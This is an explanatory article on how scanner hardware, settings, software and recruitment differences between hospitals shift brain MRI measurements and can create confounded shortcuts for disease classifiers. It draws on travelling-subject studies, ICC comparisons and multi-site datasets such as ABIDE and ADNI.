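# Site and scanner effects in multi-site medical imaging datasets

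## Site effects, brain measures and how a classifier is tested

A site effect is any systematic difference between scans from different hospitals or research centres, or between the measurements taken from those scans. Some of the difference comes from equipment, since two magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machines give slightly different pictures of the same head, and some comes from people, since no two centres recruit quite the same mix of patients and volunteers. Datasets that pool scans from many places contain both kinds of difference. Site effects cause the most trouble for computer models that learn to recognise a disease. If most of the patients in a pool came from one hospital, traces of that hospital predict the diagnosis almost as well as signs of illness do, but they no longer predict it at another hospital.

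Much of the evidence concerns the brain, and a good deal of it is based on numbers computed from scans rather than the scans themselves, so it matters how those numbers are computed.

### From a scan to a table of numbers

The usual picture of brain anatomy is a T1-weighted MRI. The scanner's magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the head, radio pulses knock them out of line, and the nuclei settle back at a speed that depends on the surrounding tissue (T1 is the time constant of that recovery). White matter, the brain's fatty wiring, recovers fastest and appears bright. Grey matter is darker, and the fluid around the brain is nearly black. Coils around the head pick up the signal from the nuclei, and a computer turns it into a three-dimensional image made of small boxes called voxels, each about a millimetre on a side.

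Scanners and settings vary even within a single planned study. *Brain patterns and risk factors in the FINGER RCT multimodal lifestyle intervention* reports that in FINGER, a Finnish trial of a lifestyle programme, the Turku site used a 3 tesla Philips scanner with 1.0 mm voxels, while Kuopio and Oulu used 1.5 tesla Siemens scanners with 1.2 mm voxels. A 1.2 mm voxel holds about 70% more tissue than a 1.0 mm one, so it blurs the brain's fine edges more.

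A software package, usually FreeSurfer, then turns the image into measurements. According to its documentation, FreeSurfer removes the skull and other non-brain tissue, evens out the brightness, and labels deep structures such as the hippocampus, which gives their volumes. For the cortex, the folded sheet of grey matter on the brain's surface, it builds a mesh along the border between white and grey matter, then pushes the mesh outward to the border between grey matter and fluid. It places each border where the brightness changes most steeply. Cortical thickness is the distance between the two surfaces.

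That distance is small. *Measuring the thickness of the human cerebral cortex from magnetic resonance images* (Fischl and Dale, 2000), which presented the method, gave a range of 1 to 4.5 mm and an average of about 2.5 mm, which is two or three voxels. The program can place a border more finely than one voxel by interpolating, but Fischl and Dale pointed out that its precision depends on the contrast and noise of the image. If one scanner renders the edge of the grey matter a little differently, the mesh settles in a different place, and the same person's cortex measures thicker or thinner.

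According to FreeSurfer's documentation, the method follows changes in brightness rather than absolute brightness, and its reliability is good across manufacturers and field strengths. Both points are fair, but a measure can rank people reliably and still give values a tenth of a millimetre lower on one scanner than on another. A classifier can use even a small shift if it is consistent.

The end product is a table with one row per person and one column per derived measure (a number computed from a scan). *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) used 55 volumes and 70 regional thicknesses per scan. Producing the table also involves human decisions. According to FreeSurfer's tutorial, the steps can fail and users should inspect the output, and the FINGER researchers excluded 27 of their 245 scans after looking at them. Software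 versions also differ, so *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* computed thickness from the ABIDE autism scans with three releases of FreeSurfer.

### Why researchers pool scans

One hospital can rarely scan enough people. In *Site effects how-to and when*, Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022) give two main reasons for pooling data across sites. A larger sample can reveal smaller effects, and a finding that holds in several independent groups is more likely to hold in general. Studies of development and ageing also need a wider range of ages than most single projects recruit, and for less common disorders one clinic may see only a few dozen suitable patients. Small samples are a particular problem for machine learning because they tend to inflate estimates of accuracy. Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of more varied people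 represents the world better but also has larger site effects.

A handful of collections recur throughout the research:

- ABIDE, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, brings together scans of autistic people and controls from independent laboratories; its first release has 1,112 scans from 17 sites.
- ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, scans older people with and without memory disorders under a standardised protocol; Wachinger and colleagues took 1,682 people at 62 sites from it.
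- UK Biobank has scanned 100,000 volunteers at four dedicated centres and is inviting 60,000 of them back for a second scan.
- ABCD, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, follows children across the United States, 11,880 of them from 21 sites at the start, according to Psychiatric News (2026).
- ENIGMA is a consortium whose member groups around the world analyse their own scans in a common way and combine the results or the data.

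Site effects can persist even when all scans are processed under a common protocol. ENIGMA's depression group combined 32 cohorts, each with scans from its own machines, and ran all of them through FreeSurfer under shared rules. *Regional brain morphology and current antidepressant use* reports that differences between sites remained in the derived measures and could seriously confound an analysis.

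### What the word "site" bundles together

A site is a place that acquires scans. In a dataset, the site label stands for the scanner, the settings and the people together, and sometimes for more than one of each. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 17 sites in the first ABIDE release mix voxel sizes or image grids under one name.

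Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, divide site effects into two kinds. Measurement bias is a systematic shift caused by how a centre scanned a person or processed the scan. The scanner effect is the part of measurement bias due to hardware, scan settings and image reconstruction. Sampling bias, which Wachinger and colleagues call selection bias, is a systematic shift caused by whom a site recruited. For example, two clinics may both enrol patients with major depression, but one may mostly see the melancholic form and the other the atypical form. Their patients' brains could then differ on average even if both clinics used the same scanner.

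The two kinds are thoroughly mixed in ABIDE's second release. The figures below cover 5 of its 18 sites and come from Xu, Xing and Guo (2026), *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns*.

| Site | Scanner | Voxel size (mm) | Mean age | Autistic people / controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus, Rotterdam | GE MR750 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 8.3 | 18 / 20 |
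| Kennedy Krieger, Baltimore | Philips Achieva | 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 | 10.4 | 32 / 133 |
| Leuven | Philips Achieva | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | 21.7 | 7 / 0 |
| NYU, New York | Siemens Allegra | 1.3 × 1.0 × 1.3 | 9.1 | 75 / 29 |
| Barrow, Phoenix | Philips Ingenia | 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.2 | 37.9 | 29 / 26 |

A model that can tell NYU's scans from Kennedy Krieger's can use that difference to help predict who is autistic, because 72% of the people at NYU are autistic, compared with 19% at Kennedy Krieger. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor is related to both the measurement and the outcome, and so creates a link between them that neither one causes. Wachinger and colleagues give the example of grey hair, which is associated with Alzheimer's disease only because both are associated with age.

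Confounding can make a classifier appear to detect a disease that has no effect on the brain. Suppose a clinic scans 200 patients with such a disease on machine A, and an institute scans 200 healthy volunteers on machine B. Machine A gives readings that are lower by a fifth of the standard deviation between people. With one measure, the best cut-off sorts only about 54% of people correctly. But a scan yields more than a hundred measures. If 125 of them carried the same shift and varied independently, the combined gap would grow with the square root of their number, to 0.2 × √125, or about 2.2 standard deviations. A classifier that added them up could then sort 87% of people correctly. Real measures are correlated, which usually makes the gain smaller.

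Machine A is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset without being a sign of the disease. Statistics cannot repair a dataset like this one, because all the patients were scanned on machine A and all the volunteers on machine B. Real datasets can come close to this, usually because hospitals specialise. Yamashita and colleagues worked with 805 people from nine Japanese sites, and all 49 of the autistic participants came from one site and all 65 of those with obsessive-compulsive disorder from another.

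### How researchers test a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class, such as patient or control. Researchers fit it on a training set and measure its performance on a test set of people who were not in the training set. They often keep a third group, the validation set, to decide when to stop training. Islam and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which site a scan came from, and divided their 1,112 people into 890 for training, 113 for validation and 109 for testing. The test is valid only if no information from the test set is used in training or data preparation. Using such information is an error called data leakage.

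The choice of people for the test set matters. In random-split testing, they come from the same sites as the training set but are held out of training. Cross-validation repeats this process with different splits so that everyone is in a test set at some point. In leave-site-out testing, whole sites are kept out of training, so the model is tested on data from new scanners and new patients.

In the two-machine example, a random split would not expose the shortcut, because the test patients also came from machine A. The model would score 87% again. At a third hospital that scans both patients and controls on a machine that reads like B, the model would correctly label 87% of the controls healthy but also label 87% of the patients healthy, so it could not tell the two groups apart. A similar problem appears in real data. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026)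 examined how well IQ predicts head movement in the scanner. Random cross-validation made the relationship look sound, but leaving whole sites out helped to reveal that it generalized poorly to other sites.

Plain accuracy can overstate a model's performance when one class is much larger than the other, so most studies report a different measure. At Kennedy Krieger, a model that labeled everyone a control would be right for 133 of 165 people, or 81%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each class, here 100% and 0%, so this model would score 50%, the level expected by chance with two classes. Chance is lower with more classes. The site classifier of Islam and colleagues chose between 17 sites, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.06. The classifier scored 0.95 on test scans from 16 of those sites.

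The other common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random control. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC needs no cut-off, which is convenient but can hide a scanner effect. If a new machine lowers everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC within that hospital don't change, but the old cut-off may now put nearly everyone in one class. Neither measure works at a site like Leuven, which has no controls.

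### Where the idea came from, and how to study it

Biologists had earlier found the same problem in gene-expression studies, where samples processed on different days or in different laboratories gave different readings. They called it the batch effect, and ComBat, now widely used to correct brain measures, was first developed to remove it from gene-expression data. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 photo collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, although the makers of most of those collections had wanted them to be as varied as possible. Some of this was due to subject matter, since one collection had more city streets and another more objects. But when Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five collections, the classifier still identified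 the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Because of such differences, average performance at recognising photos with cars in them fell from 53.4% to 27.5% when the test pictures came from a different collection. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reports that the problem persists in larger and more diverse collections, where a modern neural network identified which of three a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy.

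Unlike Torralba and Efros, medical researchers can hold the subject fixed by sending the same volunteers, known as travelling subjects, through several scanners. Any consistent difference between the scanners must then be measurement bias. Yamashita and colleagues added scans of travelling subjects to a pool of patient scans to estimate how much of a site effect comes from the scanner and how much from recruitment. However, Islam and colleagues note that travelling-subject data exist for only a few scanners.

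Wachinger and colleagues trained a classifier that predicted which of 17 studies a scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. Classifiers that predict site or study in this way show that the data contain traces of their origin, but not whether a model trained to detect disease would use them. To test this, experimenters deliberately make site correlated with outcome, then measure how the model's accuracy changes when the correlation is removed. Researchers also re-analyse real patient data to estimate how much of a published diagnostic accuracy came from site, and study chest X-rays, pathology slides and liver scans to find out whether the problem extends beyond brain MRI.

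Large pretrained models require another method, the probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's output to see what that output contains. Trials of harmonisation, the adjustment of images or derived measures to make sites comparable, test whether a correction can remove site effects while preserving biological ones. Bayer and colleagues warn that it can fail by leaving confounds behind or by removing real effects along with them. A hospital considering a model would most like to know how it will perform on the hospital's own patients and scanner, and the closest substitute for trying it there is a leave-site-out test.

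## The same people scanned on different machines

A person's cortex does not change thickness when they move between hospitals, so if a volunteer measures 2.50 mm on one scanner and 2.55 mm on another a week later, the difference comes from the equipment, the settings, the software or chance. The scanner effect is the difference that changing machines adds to chance variation, which can be sizeable because people lie differently in the scanner each time and their hydration varies. Jovicich (2009) found that the volumes of the hippocampus and several other structures varied between days on the same scanner by less than 2.3% in younger volunteers and less than 4.3% in older ones.

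### How a scanner moves a border

A scanner can distort the geometry of an image, making all or part of the brain appear too large or too small. It can also change the brightness at the edges of the grey matter, which moves the borders that the software draws. Kruggel, Turner and Muftuler (2009), in *Impact of scanner hardware and imaging protocol on image quality*, calculated that moving a border by just 0.1 mm in a cortex 3 mm thick changes the cortex's volume by about 3%, or 20 ml.

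The strength of the magnet, measured in tesla, affects how many hydrogen nuclei line up and how quickly they recover, which changes both the signal and the contrast between tissues. The cortex often measures thicker at 3 tesla than at 1.5. *Effect of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factors on Global and Regional Cortical Thickness* cites a study of 15 people by Han and colleagues in which average thickness was up to 0.17 mm greater at 3 tesla, possibly because the better contrast allows a more accurate measurement. *Robust Cortical Thickness Morphometry of Neonatal Brain* reports a trend in the same direction in newborns. But the effect of field strength depends on the scanner's manufacturer. In the ADNI data, Kruggel and colleagues found that the contrast between white and grey matter rose with field strength on Philips Achieva machines but hardly rose on GE Excite machines.

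The receive coils mostly affect noise. Kruggel and colleagues got much less noisy images from arrays of eight small coils than from single large ones, but the ratio of white-matter to grey-matter brightness was no better. With less noise, the measured position of a tissue border varies less from scan to scan, but it doesn't necessarily shift in one direction.

To locate a signal within the head, the scanner adds gradients, which are extra magnetic fields whose strength should change linearly from one side to the other. Away from the centre of the scanner, the change is no longer linear, which stretches or squeezes the image. Manufacturers know the shape of their gradient fields, so software can correct this distortion, but problems arise when sites apply the correction differently.

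For *Multi-site harmonization of 7 tesla MRI neuroimaging protocols* (2019), Clarke, Mougin and colleagues scanned one 28-year-old man at five British sites, and four more times at one of them. For each scan they measured how well the outline of his cortex overlapped with an average outline. The variance of this overlap was 40 times greater between sites than between repeat visits to one site. The team then discovered that one site had applied the gradient correction differently from the rest, and once they fixed this, the difference in variance was no longer significant. The overlap shows where the cortex lay in the image, not how thick it was. The one thickness measure they tested, for the strip of cortex that handles touch, did not differ significantly between sites.

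Sites can catch geometric errors by scanning a phantom, an object of known dimensions. *Measurement of MRI scanner performance with the ADNI phantom* reports that rescaling images to match the phantom cut geometric drift in human scans by a third or more. Phantom scans also showed that some sites had misidentified their gradient hardware.

The pulse sequence, the programmed series of radio pulses and gradients, determines how bright each tissue looks. Many voxels at a border contain two tissues, and the software uses their brightness to place the border, so a change in contrast moves the measured border. In Kruggel and colleagues' data, a 6% change in the contrast between white and grey matter, a typical difference between scans, was associated with a 2% change in measured brain volume. ADNI had scanned 172 people on two different machines about a month apart, and Kruggel and colleagues used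 these pairs to work out which way the borders shifted on each type of scanner. The table gives the differences in millilitres, for brains that averaged about 1,195 ml. "None" means no significant difference.

| Scanner | White matter | Grey matter | Whole brain | Likely shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Excite, 1.5 T | +87 | −52 | +31 | Both borders outward |
| GE Genesis, 1.5 T | none | −44 | −55 | Outer border inward |
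| Philips Achieva, 3 T | −109 | none | −117 | Both borders inward |
| Siemens Allegra, 3 T | −79 | none | −56 | Both borders inward |
| Siemens Trio, 3 T | −47 | +48 | none | Inner border inward |

The Achieva and the Allegra had the highest contrast of these machines, while the Excite had low contrast and the opposite shift. On the Trio, the inner border of the cortex lies further in, so some white matter is counted as cortex, which fits the reports of thicker cortex at 3 tesla.

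Two sites can run the same sequence with different settings. *The Canadian Dementia Imaging Protocol* covers 86 scans of one person on various machines. On Philips scanners, the person's measured brain volume varied less when the site used the protocol's voxel size. On GE scanners, it varied less when two timing settings were within 5% of the protocol's values. Larger voxels mix more tissue at each border, so voxel size should have some effect. However, *Effect of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factors* cites a study of 11 people by Wonderlick and colleagues in which thickness and volume measurements were fairly consistent across sequences and resolutions.

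A computer then reconstructs the image, partly by merging the signals from all the coils. Each coil receives a stronger signal from the tissue nearest to it, and manufacturers correct for this with different formulas. Clarke and colleagues replaced the standard formula on their Siemens machines with one close to Philips's, which reduced the uneven contrast across the image. Manufacturers also differ in how they speed up a scan by collecting less data and computing the rest, as *A Comparison of Accelerated and Non-accelerated MRI Scans for Brain Volume* notes. The loss of precision from faster scanning can be small. In *Brain morphometry in older adults with and without dementia*, the average error between two sessions was 2.8% for the standard ADNI scan and 3.3% to 3.4% for scans about five times as fast.

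Finally, the version of the software that draws the borders also matters. Parsons, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Longitudinal stability of cortical grey matter measures varies across brain regions* that FreeSurfer 5.3 calculated a cortical region's volume by multiplying its thickness by its area, whereas versions from 6.0 onwards use a more accurate method. If sites process their own scans with different versions, they can get different volumes even when their scanners are identical.

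### Measuring agreement

Most repeat-scan studies report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between people:

ICC = B / (B + S + E)

B is the variance between people, S is the variance due to a consistent shift between scanners, and E is the variance of random error. A value of 1 means that every person gets the same reading on every scanner. By a common convention, values above 0.75 are considered excellent.

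A second version of the coefficient leaves out S and measures consistency, while the version with S measures absolute agreement. Parsons and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test on which everybody scores two points higher the second time. Consistency equals 1 because everyone keeps their place in the ranking, but absolute agreement is lower. An ordinary correlation is also unaffected by such a shift.

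Even the stricter version can be high when two scanners disagree. Suppose people's thickness varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm, random error has a standard deviation of 0.04 mm, and one scanner reads 0.05 mm higher than the other, or about 2% of a typical thickness. With two scanners, S is half the squared shift, so the coefficient is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.00125 + 0.0016), or 0.89. In a more varied sample, with a standard deviation of 0.30 mm, the same scanners would give a coefficient of 0.97.

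A coefficient of 0.89 is reassuring for a study of whether people with thicker cortex do better on a memory test, because people keep much the same ranking across machines. It is much less reassuring for training a classifier on pooled scans, because the shift of 0.05 mm is a third of the standard deviation between people. In the earlier two-machine example, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, repeated across 125 independent measures, was enough to sort 87% of people correctly by machine.

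### Studies that found large differences

*Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter* (Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues, 2021) found this combination of high agreement and a clear shift. Researchers running LIFE-Adult, a German population study with five to seven years between visits, had to decide whether to upgrade their Siemens Verio scanner to a Skyra before the second visit. If every first scan came from the old machine and every second scan from the new one, they could not separate the effects of ageing from those of the upgrade. Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues therefore scanned 116 healthy adults on a Verio and, typically about eight weeks later, on a Skyra. Both were 3 tesla machines running the same sequence.

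The ICC for thickness averaged 0.91 and was at least 0.82 in every region. Yet thickness differed significantly between the machines in 67% of the 64 cortical regions, and volume in 91%. The differences were mostly around 2% to 3% and went in both directions. The inner surface of the frontal lobe measured thicker on the Skyra, and the outer part of the occipital lobe measured thicker on the Verio. Averaged over all regions, thickness differed by only 0.2%, so comparing whole-brain averages would have missed most of the effect.

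The hippocampus measured about 2% larger on the Skyra. Older adults lose roughly 1% of hippocampal volume a year, so an upgrade to the Skyra between visits could hide about two years of shrinkage.

Medawar and colleagues looked for the cause. The older Verio had better contrast, and scans with better contrast tended to show thicker cortex, but this did not explain the regional pattern. Gradient distortion did not explain it either, because 62.5% of regions still differed after the same correction on both machines. The mismatch was worst with each scanner's default images, which were corrected for gradient distortion on the Skyra but not on the Verio. They suspect a mixture of scaling and brightness differences. Because they compared two separate machines rather than one machine before and after an upgrade, they think their figures overstate the effect of a real upgrade.

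Measurements from one manufacturer's scanners can differ more than this. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) scanned the same 14 healthy adults on four 3 tesla GE scanners at three Japanese universities within three months. Of 82 regional volumes, 40 differed significantly between scanners, and the ICC averaged only 0.60, compared with 0.98 for cortical volume in Medawar and colleagues' study. Part of the gap may come from software. Medawar and colleagues used FreeSurfer's mode for repeated scans, which builds a template from all of a person's images and starts each measurement from it, making the results more alike. This mode doesn't help with people who have only one scan, so pooled datasets made up mostly of such people may have larger scanner effects than studies using the mode suggest.

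Measured volumes of deep brain structures can shift a great deal when field strength, manufacturer and sequence all change. Alelyani, Gameraddin and colleagues (2026), in *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, scanned 38 healthy young adults in Saudi Arabia on a 1.5 tesla GE machine and a 3 tesla Siemens machine on the same day. Whole-brain volume differed by 0.6%, with an ICC of 0.993. But at 3 tesla the putamen measured 13% larger, the thalamus 7% smaller, and the nucleus accumbens, a small structure involved in reward, 36% larger. The accumbens still had an ICC of 0.82 because Alelyani and colleagues used the consistency version, which ignores a constant difference between machines. The shift in the accumbens was larger than the spread between people, so an absolute-agreement coefficient could not have been that high.

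The manufacturer itself seems to matter. In *Inter- and Intra-Scanner Variability of Automated Brain Volumetry*, researchers scanned five people with memory disorders and five controls on three machines within two hours. Brain volumes measured on two scanners from the same manufacturer differed only somewhat more than those from repeat scans on one machine. The differences were larger between scanners from different manufacturers.

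Kruggel and colleagues compared pairs of scans of the same people in ADNI. Brain volume typically differed by 0.3% between scans on the same machine (41 people) and by 4.8% between scans on different machines (172 people). For comparison, ADNI patients with Alzheimer's disease had 3.2% less brain volume than the healthy controls. The standard deviation for brain volume was about ten times larger across machines (4.64%, up from 0.47%), so the variance, which is its square, was almost a hundred times larger. The increase of up to tenfold in the paper's abstract is mislabeled as an increase in variance.

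That figure is probably close to a worst case. Exactly half of the 344 scans came from 1.5 tesla machines and half from 3 tesla machines, which suggests that every pair included one scan at each field strength. Kruggel and colleagues also left out ADNI's usual geometric correction, and their software sorted voxels by brightness, whereas FreeSurfer places tissue boundaries where brightness changes most steeply. In a coordinated study, variation between scanners may more typically be three times the variation within one. *Reproducibility of Structural and Diffusion Tensor Imaging in the TACERN Multi-Center Study* reports that regional volumes from repeated scans of volunteers varied by 3.3% between seven scanners and by 1.1% within one.

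Scanners can also differ in how much their repeated measurements vary. Parsons and colleagues analysed 7,269 children in the ABCD study who had two scans about two years apart. The ICC for cortical thickness averaged 0.83 at the 13 sites with Siemens scanners, 0.72 at the three with Philips scanners and 0.69 at the five with GE scanners. The children did not travel between scanners, so these figures don't measure the shift from one machine to another. They also count real differences in how fast children's brains mature as error. However, that should affect all sites about equally, and Parsons and colleagues found that the variation between children was similar across sites while the error variance was not. With only three Philips sites, the effect of the manufacturer is hard to separate from that of local practice.

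### Studies that found little or none

Treit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Relationships between Head Circumference, Brain Volume and Cognition in Children*, scanned the same eight adults twice at each of four Canadian sites, on three Siemens machines and one Philips. Whole-brain volume had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.994. It varied by 1.5% within a person and by 7.7% between people, and they concluded that they could combine the data with limited risk of bias. That was reasonable for their purpose, because they were comparing children exposed to alcohol before birth with controls, and the exposed boys had 8.8% less brain volume. A variation of 1.5% would matter far more in a study of ageing, or for a classifier that can add up small shifts across many regions.

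Krogsrud, Mowinckel and colleagues (2021), in *Relationships between apparent cortical thickness and working memory across the lifespan*, scanned 307 people on a 1.5 tesla Siemens Avanto and a 3 tesla Siemens Skyra on the same day. Average cortical thickness correlated at 0.91 between the machines. The correlation would be just as high if every Skyra reading were 0.2 mm greater, but Krogsrud and colleagues also compared the means and found no significant difference. This is better evidence than Han and colleagues' study of 15 people, and it suggests that going from 1.5 to 3 tesla need not shift the average. It does not rule out regional shifts, because the test used the average over the whole cortex, where the opposite shifts that Medawar and colleagues found would nearly cancel.

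The most direct challenge is *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* (Richter, Winzeck and colleagues, 2022), which found no significant scanner effect on volume or thickness. The study compared 62 people scanned twice on one machine with 23 people scanned on two different machines. All the machines were 3 tesla Siemens models with identical settings for the anatomical scan. A person's two scans differed by about the same amount in both groups. The study did find marked scanner effects in diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water in tissue, so its method can detect large effects.

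The comparison is much weaker at detecting a small shift. In the example above, the shift was 0.05 mm and the random error 0.04 mm. If all 23 people had gone from the same first scanner to the same second one, a test of whether their readings rose on average would easily detect the shift, with a t statistic of about 4, where about 2 is significant. Comparing the size of their discrepancies with those of the other 62 people would give a t of about 1.7, which is not significant. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. They also used large regions, such as whole lobes, in which local shifts can average out. Their result does support the idea that matched machines and settings keep scanner effects on anatomy small, and they found that ComBat brought no benefit in that situation.

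The evidence on upgrades is mixed for similar reasons. According to *Reproducibility of Structural, Resting-State BOLD and DTI Data between Identical Scanners*, two earlier studies found that pooling scans from before and after an upgrade from a Siemens Sonata to an Avanto did not make measurements less reproducible, even though the upgrade replaced the magnet, gradients and software. One of them, Jovicich's, had 15 older volunteers and two groups of five younger ones. Samples of that size can rule out a large loss of precision, but not a consistent shift of 1% or 2% in a particular region.

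### Who travels, and who does not

Scanning people on several machines is expensive, and patients are often too ill or too restless for it. Most travelling subjects are therefore healthy adults, and many are young. The median age in Medawar and colleagues' study was 28. The ADNI pairs are an exception, since most of those people had memory problems. Shou and colleagues used 14 adults, whose average age was 32, to correct scans of children mostly aged 8 to 15. That works only if a scanner shifts the border between grey and white matter in a child's brain as it does in an adult's, and the contrast between the two tissues changes with age. The volunteers are also scanned within weeks or months, while a study may collect scans for years as sites repair and upgrade their machines.

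A larger limitation of travelling-subject studies is that they can't show how sites differ in whom they recruit. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, analysed 818 people from 58 ADNI sites, each with its own scanner. Average thickness differed between scanners at 92% of the points they examined in the brain, even after adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis and a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Because each scanner was used on a different group of people, some of that difference may come from the people rather than the scanners. Travelling subjects can isolate the scanner effect, but estimating the recruitment effect as well requires data from patients scanned on the same machines, as in Yamashita and colleagues' study.

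## Separating the scanner from the people a site recruits

The cortex thins with age in adults, and men's brains are larger on average than women's, so a site's average cortical thickness and brain volume depend on whom it recruits. Because researchers choose participants to answer a particular question, the datasets that Wachinger and colleagues pooled differ widely in the people they include.

| Collection | Mean age (standard deviation) | Male | People with a diagnosis |
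|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 9.9 (0.6) | 52% | not coded |
| ABIDE, second release | 15.2 (9.4) | 76% | 46%, autism |
| ABIDE, first release | 17.1 (8.1) | 85% | 48%, autism |
| Human Connectome Project | 28.8 (3.7) | 46% | none |
| COBRE | 37.0 (12.8) | 75% | 49%, schizophrenia |
| UK Biobank | 62.8 (7.5) | 48% | 13%, various |
| ADNI | 73.6 (7.2) | 55% | 68%, memory disorders |

ABCD scans children and UK Biobank scans middle-aged and older adults, so any brain feature that changes between those ages distinguishes the two datasets, regardless of the scanner. A classifier given only age and sex identified the correct dataset out of 17 for 37.9% of people.

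Sites within one planned project can differ almost as much. In the Japanese pool that Yamashita and colleagues studied, three sites used Siemens Verio scanners with the same type of coil. Their healthy controls averaged 23 years old at a research institute in Kyoto, 31 at Showa University in Tokyo and 44 at a centre in Hiroshima. Men made up 80% of the controls at Showa, compared with half in Hiroshima.

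Studies often recruit patients and controls differently, too. Shou and colleagues recruited children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from three university hospitals and controls from the local community, excluding any child who had received special educational support. The ADHD group was 93% boys and averaged 10.3 years old, while the controls were 67% boys and averaged 12.7. After correcting for scanner differences and including age and sex in the statistical model, they found that 10 of 82 brain regions were smaller in the ADHD group. When they matched the groups on age, sex and handedness, only one region still differed. Matching cut the sample from 294 to 188, which accounts for some of the lost differences, but they think age, sex and handedness may explain the rest.

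Recruits can differ in ways that a table of age and sex doesn't show. In *Sample composition alters associations between age and brain structure*, LeWinn, Sheridan and colleagues (2017) used scans of 1,162 American children aged 3 to 18 and weighted the sample to match the US Census in socioeconomic status, race and ethnicity, and sex. According to *Socioeconomic Factors in Brain Research*, weighting changed the shape of the growth curve, and structures deep in the brain matured before the cortex in the weighted sample but not in the original one. Two sites that recruit from richer and poorer neighbourhoods could therefore get different results about brain development even if they used the same scanner. Clinics also see patients at different stages of illness and on different treatments, which Yamashita and colleagues did not control for.

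### One equation for two datasets

Yamashita and colleagues scanned people lying still for five to ten minutes with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They divided the brain into 268 regions, giving 35,778 pairs, and calculated how closely activity in each pair rose and fell together. This correlation is called functional connectivity. In the pool of 805 patients and controls, it differed significantly between the nine sites for 11,888 pairs, or 33%.

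That figure mixes scanners with people. To separate them, nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 travelled to 12 sites, including all nine in the pool, for a total of 411 scanning sessions. Yamashita and colleagues then fitted two equations at once for each connection:

Person in the pool: connection = average + m + s + d + noise

Travelling subject: connection = average + m + p + noise

Here m is the site's measurement bias, and s is its sampling bias, which has separate values for controls, people with depression and people with schizophrenia. The disorder effect, d, is zero for controls, and p is how one traveller differs from the others. The noise term includes individual differences in the pool, because each person there had only one scan.

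Separating the two effects requires both datasets. Suppose a site's controls have a connection 0.05 stronger than the average across sites. In the pool, m and s always occur together, so the scanner could account for all of the 0.05 or none of it. If the connection also measures 0.03 stronger in the travelling men at that site, the scanner accounts for 0.03 and recruitment for the other 0.02. The travellers' data alone would show the scanner's 0.03 but not the 0.02 from recruitment.

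The method assumes that scanners affect patients and healthy travellers alike. Its equations also have no unique solution, so Yamashita and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the estimates small. Without the penalty, the two biases at a site tended to have opposite signs, even in data shuffled to make site meaningless. The team tuned the penalty to minimise this artefact, but such a penalty shrinks estimates from small groups the most, so the sizes below are approximate. These estimates also come from only six of the nine sites in the pool, the ones that followed the common scanning protocol.

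### How large the effects were

Each effect consists of 35,778 numbers, one per connection, centred near zero. Yamashita and colleagues measured the size of each effect as the standard deviation of its numbers.

| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias among controls | 0.027 |
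| Sampling bias among people with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias among people with depression | 0.021 |

On average, the scanner changed connections more than any of the three disorders did. The paper's abstract describes both kinds of bias as greater than or equal to the disorder effects, which overstates the sampling bias. Average sampling bias was smaller than every disorder effect, and the paper reports only that the largest single sampling bias significantly exceeded the effect of depression. Elsewhere the paper uses "comparable", which is fairer. The autism figure also includes some sampling bias, because all the autistic participants came from Showa.

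The pattern of a scanner's effect matters to a classifier as well as its size. If scanners and disorders altered connections in unrelated patterns, a classifier could be trained to discount the scanner's effect. The absolute correlation between the two patterns averaged 0.13 and reached 0.31 for depression and the bias of Showa's scanner. Yamashita and colleagues concluded that the patterns were not distinct enough. Their significance test is weak evidence for this, because it compared absolute correlations with zero, and even unrelated patterns have absolute correlations above zero by chance.

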